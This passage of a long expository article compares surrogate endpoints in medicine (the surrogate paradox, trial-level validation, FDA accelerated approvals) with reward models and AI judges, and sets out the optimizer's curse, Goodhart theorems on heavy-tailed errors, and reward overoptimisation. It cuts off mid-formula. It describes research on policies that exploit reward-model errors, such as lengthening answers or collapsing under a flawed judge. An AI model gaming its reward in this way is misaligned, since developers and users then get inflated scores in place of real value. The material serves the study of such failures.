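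Checking these conditions requires outcomes for treated patients, which a surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, developed a method that can screen thousands of genes as possible surrogates for the response to a vaccine. Their method also needs assumptions to avoid the paradox.

Yin and colleagues derived a criterion for ruling out the paradox without outcome data from the new treatment. It uses the surrogate in both groups, the outcome under the standard treatment, and γ, the causal effect of the surrogate on the outcome, which must come from other research. If the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, a large enough γ rules out the paradox. The criterion cannot be made sharper with the same data, because whenever it fails, some process with a paradox could have produced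 those data.

The required γ can be much larger than any achievable effect. In the first arrhythmia example, the threshold is the share of treated patients who still have arrhythmia (10%) plus the share of untreated patients who have a normal rhythm and survive (58.2%). A normal rhythm would have to raise survival by more than 68 percentage points. It actually raises survival by 9 points, and the effect could not be much larger, because only 12% of patients with arrhythmia die.

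Yin and colleagues had the same difficulty with real data on blood pressure in people with type 2 diabetes. Using a global figure for deaths due to high blood pressure, they estimated that normal blood pressure raised ten-year survival by 1.35 percentage points. Excluding the paradox would have required an effect of more than 68.8 points, or more than 92.7 if the treatment could also affect survival other than through blood pressure. The data were consistent with intensive treatment changing survival by anything from −33 to +17 points, so the surrogate could not show whether the treatment helped or harmed survival.

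Recent work therefore tries to measure the risk of a paradox instead of ruling it out. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, use one study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome and a new study that measured only the surrogate. They let the relationship between surrogate and outcome in the new study differ from that in the earlier study by a controlled amount, then estimate the range of possible treatment effects on the unmeasured outcome, and they apply this method to two HIV trials. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, extend the method to several earlier studies and estimate the probability of a paradox in the new study.

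The answer depends on how large a departure the analyst allows. A developer who has user outcomes for an earlier model but only reward scores for a new one could apply the same idea. The developer would need to allow for a larger departure than a medical researcher would, because reward training favors outputs that score high even when the score is undeserved, and a drug has no similar tendency to exploit weaknesses in a blood test.

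*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes a worst-case approach to the pairs of values that researchers never see together. The method transforms the surrogate and uses the treatment's effect on it to predict each patient's benefit. It then calculates how much this improves on predicting no benefit for anyone, under the least favourable of a chosen set of pairings that fit the data. If no transformation guarantees an improvement, the method shrinks the transformed surrogate to zero, which means not using it. This caution makes the prediction less accurate when the surrogate is good.

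A positive result guarantees that the two effects tend to go together across patients, but it does not by itself exclude the ordinary paradox. Suppose the treatment improves the surrogate by 1.5 and the outcome by 1 in half of all patients, and worsens the surrogate by 0.5 and the outcome by 2 in the other half. The effects agree in direction for every patient, and predicting individual benefits from the surrogate is more accurate than assuming there are none. Yet the average surrogate improves by 0.5 while the average outcome worsens by 0.5. The paper gives further conditions that exclude this case.

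VanderWeele concluded that the best way to assess the risk that a surrogate will mislead is to see, across many trials, how well the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome.

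## Validating a surrogate across many interventions, in medicine and in AI

A single trial gives one estimate of a treatment's effect on the surrogate and one of its effect on the outcome, which is too little to show that the two effects vary together. In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out that, under mild assumptions, any variable that the treatment affects can be rescaled so that the treatment's average effect on it equals the average effect on the outcome. Trials of other treatments would show that most such matches are coincidences. Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues therefore proposed in 2000 to validate surrogates on data from many trials.

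### Two kinds of association

Let Z be 1 for patients on the new treatment and 0 for the others. For patient j in trial i, the model is

S_ij = μ_i + α_i Z_ij + e_ij (surrogate)

T_ij = ν_i + β_i Z_ij + u_ij (true outcome).

Here α_i and β_i are the treatment's effects in trial i, and e and u are each patient's residuals. Individual-level association is the correlation between e and u. It is high if patients who do better on the surrogate than others in the same trial and treatment group also do better on the outcome. Trial-level association, in its simplest form, is the squared correlation between α_i and β_i across trials, called the trial-level R². A value of 1 means the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome exactly, and 0 means it is useless for a linear prediction. Because α_i and β_i are estimated from the same patients, the analysis has to allow for their sampling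 errors.

In the invented trials below, a patient counts as responding if their tumour shrinks. In every control group, 20% of patients respond and 60% survive five years.

| Drug | Patients who respond | Survival of responders | Survival of non-responders | Survival overall | Effect on response | Effect on survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 83% | 53% | 62% | +10 | +2 |
| B | 40% | 82% | 52% | 64% | +20 | +4 |
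| C | 50% | 76% | 46% | 61% | +30 | +1 |
| D | 60% | 75% | 45% | 63% | +40 | +3 |

On every drug, responders are 30 percentage points more likely to survive than non-responders, so a doctor would be right to tell a responder that the outlook is good. But the trial-level R² is exactly zero. If response itself added 30 points to the chance of survival, and the drugs had no other effect, drug D would have raised survival by 12 points instead of 3.

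Some breast cancer patients receive drugs before surgery. If the surgeon then finds no invasive cancer left, doctors call this a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a meta-analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. The rate of relapse, other cancer events or death was 56% lower in patients with a complete response than in the rest. The trial-level R² was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.25.

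Confounding and direct effects of the drugs, both familiar from the surrogate paradox, can produce such a gap. Buyse and colleagues add that doctors react to the surrogate, which they consider arguably the most important cause. If doctors give stronger treatment after surgery to patients without a complete response, those patients may catch up. A drug that produces fewer complete responses could then do as well on survival as one that produces more, even if the drug affects survival only through the surrogate.

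Other surrogates pass at both the patient level and the trial level. In eight trials of drugs for HER2-positive early breast cancer, with 21,480 patients, the patient-level correlation between disease-free survival and overall survival was 0.90, and the trial-level R² was 0.85. That analysis left out one outlying trial. Using the surrogate saves years, because 20% of patients had relapsed or died after about 6 years, while deaths alone took about 13 years to reach 20%.

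Even when R² is high, a small effect on the surrogate may not predict a real benefit on the outcome. Statisticians therefore use the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts such a benefit with statistical confidence. Suppose past trials show that each extra point of response brings 0.3 points of survival, and that predictions for a new trial have a margin of error of 6 points either way. A drug then has to raise response by more than 20 points before the predicted survival gain is clearly above zero. With a margin of 15 points, the threshold would be 50, which few drugs could reach.

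*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (Wheaton and Bujkiewicz, 2025) gives an example from NICE, the body that decides which drugs the health service in England and Wales should pay for. In one appraisal, the threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.77 for recurrence-free survival, a 23% cut in the rate of recurrence or death. The drug achieved 0.57, a 43% cut.

Thresholds and R² values are estimated from particular treatments and may not hold for others. In advanced colorectal cancer, researchers compared survival without tumour growth (progression-free survival) with overall survival. Across 10 trials from a period when fluorouracil-based drugs were the only option for patients whose cancer progressed, the trial-level R² was 0.98. In a later analysis of 22 trials, after other treatments had become available, it was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues also warn that a drug with a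 new mechanism may have quite different direct and indirect effects from those of older drugs, so even an excellent meta-analysis may not apply to it.

### The record in drug approval

Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as the primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. Trial-level evidence for surrogates is much rarer. In *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), Joshua Wallach and colleagues took 37 markers for chronic diseases other than cancer from a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) table of surrogates that the agency may accept. They searched for meta-analyses of trials that compared effects on the marker with effects on a clinical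 outcome, and found none for 22 of the markers. For the other 15, they found 109 pairs of a marker and an outcome. Of the 59 pairs with a correlation or an R², only 10 met their standard for a strong association, an R² of at least 0.72 or a correlation of at least 0.85.

A missing meta-analysis does not show that a marker is bad, and the FDA may hold data that nobody has published. According to *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints* (Jordan, 2024), Wallach recommends that the table summarise the evidence for each marker or state that there is none. The pattern is similar in NICE's appraisals of cancer drugs, where Wheaton and Bujkiewicz found 37 uses of surrogates across 18 appraisals. Companies supported 11 of them with randomised trials, 7 with observational studies and 12 with clinical opinion, and offered no evidence for the remaining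 7.

The FDA's accelerated approval pathway allows drugs for serious conditions to be approved on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The manufacturer must then run confirmatory trials, which partly test whether the benefit follows. Ian Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, counted a benefit only if patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. The American Association for Cancer Research summarises their results in *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024). Of 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, 43% had shown a benefit after a median of 6.3 years. The FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, 22% had left the market, and 15% were still waiting for results. Among all 48 conversions up to 2023, 40% were based on overall survival and 44%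 on progression-free survival, which is itself a surrogate.

AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* describes a 2025 study that found similar reliance on surrogates outside cancer. Of the 50 accelerated approvals it examined, the FDA had converted 19 to regular approval, 10 of them based on surrogates. Seven of the 19 conversions used the same endpoint as the original approval. A trial that reuses the endpoint can confirm a drug's effect on the surrogate, but it doesn't test whether the surrogate predicts benefit to patients. Regular approvals can also rest on surrogates from the start. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study which found that most FDA approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based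 on surrogates.

Defenders of accelerated approval object to the 2024 study's standard of proof. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* cites imatinib, which turned chronic myelogenous leukaemia from a fatal disease into a manageable one. The FDA approved it on surrogates in 2001 and gave it full approval two years later based on progression-free survival. There is no randomised trial designed to detect a survival benefit, and the editorial argues that there never will be. By the study's standard, a drug like this could count as unproven. FDA staff reviewed 25 years of accelerated cancer approvals and found that more than half had a confirmed benefit, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*.

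There is also evidence that early access helped patients. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared patients in ordinary care and found better outcomes with most of the accelerated-approval drugs it studied than with existing treatments. Three of its four authors work for the drug company Genentech. The patients were also not randomised, so those on the new drugs may have differed from the others.

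Amyloid plaque has partly recovered from early failures as a surrogate in Alzheimer's disease. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* (Chen, Hutchison and colleagues, 2026) notes that the first antibodies against amyloid removed little plaque and did not slow the disease. Newer ones removed much more. The FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval based on plaque reduction in January 2023 and full approval six months later, after a large trial showed slower clinical decline. Several of the review's authors work for Biogen, which helped develop lecanemab. The review compares effects across drugs, which is the right kind of evidence, but all the drugs are antibodies that clear plaque, so its argument would not cover a drug that lowered amyloid in some other way.

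### Reward models that rank well and teach badly

In AI, each newly trained model can count as a treatment, and its score from a reward model or an AI judge as the surrogate. Individual-level association means that higher-scoring answers tend to be better, while trial-level association means that models with larger gains in score bring larger gains in value to users.

Benchmarks for reward models measure individual-level agreement by counting how often the reward model prefers the right answer among answers of known quality. Several groups have checked whether this accuracy predicts the results when developers use the reward model. They vary the reward model and keep the rest of the procedure fixed, so their correlations are not trial-level R² values, but they are relevant to the same gap between ranking answers and improving policies.

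The largest comparison is in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in which the reward model mostly has to pick one correct answer out of four. The paper reports using 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between benchmark score and average result was 0.87. The paper also reports training a policy with PPO on each of 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring between about 50 and 68 produced similarly good policies. Some of the top scorers barely improved the policy. These had been trained from a different base model than the policy, or on prompts unlike those used in the PPO training.

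Best-of-16 only selects among answers that the original policy would write, whereas PPO changes which answers appear. The benchmark therefore predicts performance well when the distribution of answers stays nearly fixed. The benchmark's paper recommends that developers copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model within their own training setup instead of downloading the model.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a sharper contrast between two AI judges that reason in words before choosing an answer.

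| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on three benchmarks | 74.1%, 87.9%, 65.2% | 74.7%, 88.5%, 65.1% |
| Correct choices with a wrong reason | 40.0%, 20.1%, 36.9% | 59.0%, 36.7%, 62.4% |
| Policy trained on the judge's choices | kept improving | collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both training runs, so it did not reveal the collapse. To look for a cause, Lai and colleagues compared each judge's stated reasons with reference explanations. In their illustration, a user has frozen during a presentation. A judge correctly picks the kinder reply, but does so because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such choices can learn to write bullet points. When the researchers trained judges to give the right reasons as well as the right choices, the resulting policies improved on several kinds of task. However, another AI model wrote the reference explanations, and a judge's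 stated reason may not be the actual reason for its choice.

Smaller findings are consistent with this. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), reward models with higher scores on the original RewardBench did not necessarily produce policies that did better in a test of open-ended chat. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model made the policy's answers longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length stable. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.37 with their ranking by PPO results, which is still weak but better than the 0.03 and 0.14 for two rival benchmarks.

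Even at the individual level, a score may add little to what developers already know. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI judges rate how well coding agents worked in 1,255 attempts to write a test for a software bug. The true outcome was whether the test detected that bug, which neither the agents nor the judges could check. Ratings from four judges with up to 14 billion parameters did not measurably improve a prediction based on the attempt's cost and whether the test ran and failed as it should. Ratings from a judge with 32 billion parameters improved it a little, but simple counts of the agent's actions gave most of the same improvement.

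### Auditing an AI judge

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) adapt surrogate methods to the common task of choosing among several versions of an AI system when good ratings are expensive and an AI judge is cheap. They distinguish three ways to use the judge's score.

| Use of the score | Assumption about the score | True outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| To make estimates more precise | None | In every setting |
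| As a substitute within one setting | With other known features, it captures the expected outcome there | Once, for calibration |
| As a substitute in new settings, with an audit | The calibration's average error stays at zero, which the audit tests | Once, then a small sample per setting |

They pursue the audited version. First they collect true ratings Y for a small sample of the current policy's answers and fit a curve f that converts the judge's score S into an expected rating. The curve may not fall as the score rises, though a more flexible version also adjusts for answer length. For a new policy π′, the average true rating is, by simple addition,

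E[Y] = E[f(S)] + E[Y − f(S)],

with all averages over that policy's answers. The converted scores therefore give the right average if and only if the last term is zero. Landesberg and Narayan estimate it from 50 to 200 true ratings of the new policy's answers. If it differs clearly from zero, developers should recalibrate or decline to report a value. This condition is weaker than Prentice's, because errors on different answers may cancel.

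In the wordy assistant example, a curve calibrated on answers of 100 and 200 words converts a score of 6 into 4 points. If a new policy writes 300-word answers that also score 6 but are worth only 3 points, the average error is −1. If errors vary between answers with a standard deviation of 2, an audit with 100 true ratings estimates the average error to within about 0.4 points, which is precise enough to detect it.

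The main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The five policies were a Llama model, a copy of it with a different random seed, a larger Llama model, the first model with another system prompt, and a model told to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the ratings treated as true.

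With about 5,000 prompts and true ratings for 5% of the sample, the method ordered 99% of pairs of policies correctly, at a cost of $4.05 instead of $55. Averaged over all sample sizes and shares of true ratings, it ordered 94% correctly, compared with 91% for the raw judge, so calibration improved the ranking only modestly. It improved the estimated values far more, reducing the typical error by about 70%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, whereas those computed from raw scores never did.

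The calibration carried over to the copy, the larger model and the new system prompt. It failed for the unhelpful policy, where the calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The audit detected this error, which did not change the policy's rank. In a separate coding experiment, GPT-4o mini overrated its own work by 0.065.

Attempts to save money by reweighting old answers to stand in for a new policy's also failed. They ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, no better than chance. The old policy had rarely written the kind of text the new ones typically wrote, and the probabilities needed for the weights were unreliable even for the copy.

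A passed audit is weak evidence when the policies being compared are close. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 true ratings give a standard error of 0.02, so the audit would detect an average error of 0.31 but could easily miss one of 0.02, which might decide between two good models. An average error of zero can also hide that an assistant has improved for some users and got worse for others, and Landesberg and Narayan recommend separate audits for groups where that matters. A more important limit for reward training is that none of the five policies had learned from the judge's scores. The experiment therefore tests whether a calibration holds when the model or instructions change, but not whether it holds under optimisation against the judge.

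### When to pay for the true outcome

An audit that samples answers at random spends much of its budget on answers that could not change any decision. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, study a system that repeatedly chooses an action, sees a free surrogate and then decides whether to buy the true outcome. It can afford B purchases in T rounds. Let h be its prediction of the outcome Y from the surrogate, ρ the probability of a purchase, and Q equal to 1 if it buys and 0 if not. It learns from

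h + (Q/ρ)(Y − h).

Since Q equals ρ on average, this quantity has the same average as Y even if h is a poor prediction. A misleading surrogate therefore slows learning but does not bias it, provided that ρ is above zero wherever the outcome matters.

The remaining decision is which outcomes to measure. Write g for how much the current outcome matters to the comparison between candidate policies, and τ for the typical size of Y − h given the surrogate. The part of the variance that depends on which outcomes are measured is the average of g²τ²/ρ. For a fixed average measurement rate ρ, this is smallest when ρ is proportional to |g|τ. If two assistants would give the same answer, g is zero, and rating that answer cannot help to choose between them. If their answers differ and g is the same in two cases, a case where the surrogate's typical error is 2 points should be measured four times as often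 as one where it is half a point.

Seeing the surrogate before deciding whether to observe the outcome can greatly reduce regret. Suppose one of two actions is better, but the outcome reveals which only in 10% of rounds, and the surrogate identifies those rounds without showing which action is better. A system that sees the surrogate first can wait for such a round, observe one outcome and choose correctly from then on. Its expected regret is at most about 1 point. If it must decide before seeing the surrogate, and can observe only five outcomes in 10,000 rounds, its worst-case expected regret is at least 250 points, out of a possible 1,000.

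For a finite set of policies, Lee and Kosorok's general method has a regret bound that grows with 1 + √(T/B). If only 1% of outcomes are measured, the bound is 11 times what it would be without the √(T/B) term, and they show that this dependence on the budget is essentially unavoidable. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of possible actions, which matters little when choosing among a few models or prompts but is a problem when choosing among all possible texts. In tests on video recommendations, the advantage over a rule that ignored the surrogate was largest at intermediate budgets.

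### What past validation is worth after another round of training

The wordy assistant also shows what developers could gain from looking at effects. Suppose each round of training adds 50 words to every answer.

| Change in length | Gain in score | Gain in value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 words | +1.75 | +1.25 |
| 100 to 150 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| 150 to 200 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| 200 to 250 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

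Individual-level data on answers of up to 200 words don't show that a further round could lower value. But in the first three rounds, the gain in value is exactly the gain in score minus 0.5, so the trial-level R² is 1 and the surrogate threshold effect is 0.5 points. A developer who had measured both gains in those rounds could predict that a fourth round, which raises the score by only 0.25, would lower value.

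The prediction depends on the next round being like the earlier ones. If a stronger optimiser lengthens the assistant's answers from 100 words to 300 in a single round, the score rises by 2 points. The formula predicts a gain of 1.5 in value, but the actual gain is zero. The three earlier rounds could not have revealed this error, because none of them changed length by that much.

A meta-analysis of drug trials also assumes that the next treatment will resemble past ones, and the fall from 0.98 to 0.46 in colorectal cancer shows that this assumption can fail in medicine too. It is more likely to fail in reward training, because the algorithm searches for any way to raise the score, and each round starts from a policy that has already made the easier gains. A new reward model, a larger policy or a weaker KL penalty can each be equivalent to a drug with a new mechanism of action. Validation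 data are therefore most useful if they include policies trained against the same reward model at least as hard as developers intend to train the next policy.

AI developers can repeat the whole validation more cheaply than medical researchers can. Manyara and colleagues advise trial teams that rely on a surrogate to consider measuring the target outcome as well, partly so that others can validate the surrogate later. In AI, collecting a fresh sample of true ratings after each round would serve this purpose and also check the current policy. Both uses depend on the quality of the ratings. GPT-5 stood in for users in the Chatbot Arena experiment, and if GPT-5 and the cheap judge both overrate confident answers, auditing one against the other will not detect it.

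## Selecting the highest score: the optimizer's curse and heavy-tailed error

A proxy whose errors average to zero still overstates the value of whatever scores highest on it. Students with the top marks in one exam usually do a little worse in the next, because a top mark is partly luck and the luck does not carry over. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Best-of-n and reward training both favour high-scoring answers, so the same effect applies to them. The harm depends on how common large errors are and whether they tend to occur on bad answers.

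### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this bias the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options without bias, and a firm picks the option with the highest estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that the firm should expect disappointment. Write V for an estimate and v for a true value, and let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

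V_a − v_a ≥ V_a − v_b ≥ V_b − v_b.

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than b, and the second because no estimate exceeds V_a. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and b does not depend on them. So the firm's overestimate, on the left-hand side, averages at least zero.

With three equally good options and normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the average overestimate is 0.85. With ten options it is 1.54. The overestimate is smaller when the options really differ, because the choice then depends less on the errors. In a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average overestimate at 0.54 when the true values are −1, 0 and 1. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in its simulation.

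Errors that all the options share do less damage. If a reward model overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount, the best answer still gets the highest score.

Gelman (2026) writes in *The optimizer's curse* that the optimizer need not be making bad decisions, but a naive estimate of the value of those decisions will be too high. Suppose each candidate answer has a target value U and an error E, both standard normal and independent, and the proxy is R = U + E. Since U and E have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any score. The best of 1,000 candidates scores about 4.6 on average and is worth about 2.3. A developer who expected a value of 4.6 overestimated it, but still did better than by choosing a candidate at random, which gives an average value of 0.

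Halving every score corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking. If some scores are noisier than others, the correction can change the ranking. With a standard normal target, each score should be multiplied by 1/(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of its error. A score of 3 with s = 2 shrinks to 0.6, while a score of 2 with s = 0.5 shrinks only to 1.6, so the option with the lower score has the higher expected target value.

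Smith and Winkler's general remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior distribution and rank the options by their posterior means. If the prior and the error distribution are right, the posterior mean is the correct forecast given everything the analyst has seen, including which option came top, so no bias remains. One reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the corrected figures still rest on prior guesses about the values and the noise, and may hide old mistakes. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) similarly argue in *Embedded Agency* that it makes sense to trust the Bayesian estimate only if the model behind it contains the truth.

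### An error that strong selection finds

Suppose the target is the same, but the error E is now 10 for one candidate in 1,000, chosen at random, and 0 for all the others. The average error is 0.01, so the proxy is unbiased apart from that small constant. Its correlation with the target is 0.95, compared with 0.71 for the proxy with normal errors.

| Number of candidates | Normal error: winner's score | Normal error: winner's worth | Rare error: winner's score | Rare error: winner's worth |
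|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 10.4 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 13.2 | 3.2 |

The proxy with the rare error is clearly better with up to 100 candidates but clearly worse with 1,000. Among 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the 10-point bonus, and such a candidate nearly always wins. If exactly one has it, the winner is in effect a random draw, worth 0 on average. The winner's worth peaks at about 2.3 near 150 candidates, then falls. It recovers when the number of candidates is very large, because many then have the bonus and the proxy can again pick the best among them.

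A developer who knew the distribution of the error could correct this proxy almost completely. Scores above 5.7 are so rare without the bonus that a candidate above that level more likely has it, so the developer could subtract 10 from that candidate's score. With 1,000 candidates, the winner would then have a true value of about 3.2. A developer who didn't know the distribution would see a proxy that correlates very highly with the true value and a winning score that rises steadily with n.

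### How the tail of the error decides the outcome

The two examples differ in how fast large errors become rare. A candidate with one more point of target value needs one point less of error to reach a given score. If errors are standard normal, an error above 4 is about 110 times as probable as one above 5, and the ratio grows as the errors get larger. A very high score is therefore strong evidence of a high target value. If instead an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ (a power law), an error above 99 is only 3% more probable than one above 100, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence about the target value.

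El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turned this intuition into theorems. Both analyze how the average target value of candidates above a cutoff changes as the cutoff rises. The results below assume that target and error are independent.

| Error | Target | Average target above the cutoff |
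|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Rises without limit |
| Exponential | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Levels off |
| Power law | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | Rises without limit, and the proxy becomes more accurate |

Kwa and colleagues prove more general versions of two of these results. The average target grows without limit if the target has a finite mean and no upper bound, and if the ratio of the chance of an error above t + 1 to the chance of one above t shrinks to zero as t grows. The average target returns to its starting level if the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and the target's tail is lighter by more than a factor of t.

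Exponential errors are the boundary case, where the ratio is the same at every level, so a stricter cutoff adds no evidence about the target. If the target is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error averages 0.1, the average target stays at 0.90 for every cutoff above 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak form of Goodhart's law, because further optimisation is useless but does no harm.

In the strong form, proxy and target become negatively correlated among the top candidates. If the error's density falls as 1/x⁵ and the cutoff is 10, the candidates who pass with a target value of 0 score 13.3 on average, and those with a target value of 1 score 13.0. The worse candidates need larger errors to pass, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error exceeds it on average. Raising the cutoff further removes a larger share of the better candidates than of the worse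 ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also computed a case with a log-normal error, where the average target rose, fell and then rose again, as it does with the rare 10-point error. They have no proof of this pattern and warn that the numerical results may be unreliable.

### When the error depends on the target

Independence is a strong assumption for a reward model, since the features that make an answer bad may also cause the model to score it wrongly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption in two cases.

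In one, target and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. Among candidates that score above a high cutoff m, the target averages about

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the target varies more than the error, which makes a + c positive, so the target keeps rising. They call this case benign because the target still improves even as the correlation between proxy and target among the top candidates goes to zero. Even without their assumption, a + c has the same sign as the overall correlation between proxy and target. So if the two are jointly normal, a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the target never becomes harmful.

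In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the target is lowest. The target follows an exponential distribution, with a minimum of 0, and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x^(b−1) for x above 1. Among candidates that score above m, the target averages about 1/m^(b−1). With a cutoff of m = 100, that average is about 1/10,000 for b = 3 and 1/1,000,000 for b = 4. Raising the cutoff therefore drives the average target toward 0, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. The results for independent errors would suggest the opposite.

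Light tails alone give no protection either. Kwa and colleagues describe an example in which the target has a standard normal distribution. The proxy's error is zero for candidates worth less than −1 or more than 1, and normal with a standard deviation of 2 for the mediocre candidates in between. The proxy is unbiased at every value of the target. Yet candidates that score above 1 are worth 0.74 on average, and those that score above 3 are worth only 0.34, because nearly all of them are mediocre candidates with lucky errors. As the cutoff rises further, the average rises slowly towards 1 but never exceeds it, although Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0.

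Selection can do much more harm when the error depends on the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the target, but has a heavier tail where the target is lower. Selecting on the proxy then pushes the average target towards minus infinity. They also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how quickly users become attached to what they have been shown. Across 100,000 candidate settings, estimated and true user satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest estimate, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the best setting had a true value of 56,539.

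### Why a KL penalty may not help

With light-tailed, independent errors, the KL penalty in reward training works well in theory. If the target U and the error E are independent and standard normal, the best policy under a penalty of β has an average target value of 1/β, so weakening the penalty always raises the average. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average target value also grows without limit as the penalty weakens for other light-tailed errors, if the target has no upper bound.

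With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an enormous proxy reward at almost no cost in KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues' proof takes the answers whose reward exceeds some high level t and raises their total probability to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(reward above t)].

For an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the penalty stays near c. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks to zero as t increases.

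Suppose an answer's error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. The reference policy then produces an error above one million once in 10¹⁸ answers. A policy that produces such answers five times in a million raises the average reward by 7.5 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.00014, compared with 0.19 for even best-of-two. A divergence that small cannot raise the average of a standard normal target by more than 0.02, so nearly all of the gain in reward is error.

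This proof does not assume independence, but it shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow during training, in which case the target could still improve. They add that bounding the reward would rule out the problem but can distort the objective. For example, if an automated trader's reward cannot fall below a set limit, the trader may have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

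### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normal. Its scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens were harder to classify and included one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The smaller model's scores for random strings looked normally distributed.

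Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also used an algorithm that searches for high-scoring strings. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary texts. The chat model would almost never write this string, so a policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from that model, yet gain only 0.02 points of reward. Ordinary selection of good answers gains much more reward for the same divergence.

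These results make the exploit in the theorem look unlikely for those two models. A better search might still find higher scores, and both models are several years old. The experiment did not measure the target, so light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed. Even light-tailed errors guarantee a good outcome only if they are independent of the target, and experiments on overoptimisation suggest that they are not.

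### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a way to measure the target exactly. They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people, used it to label comparisons, and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gain in gold score with

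d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

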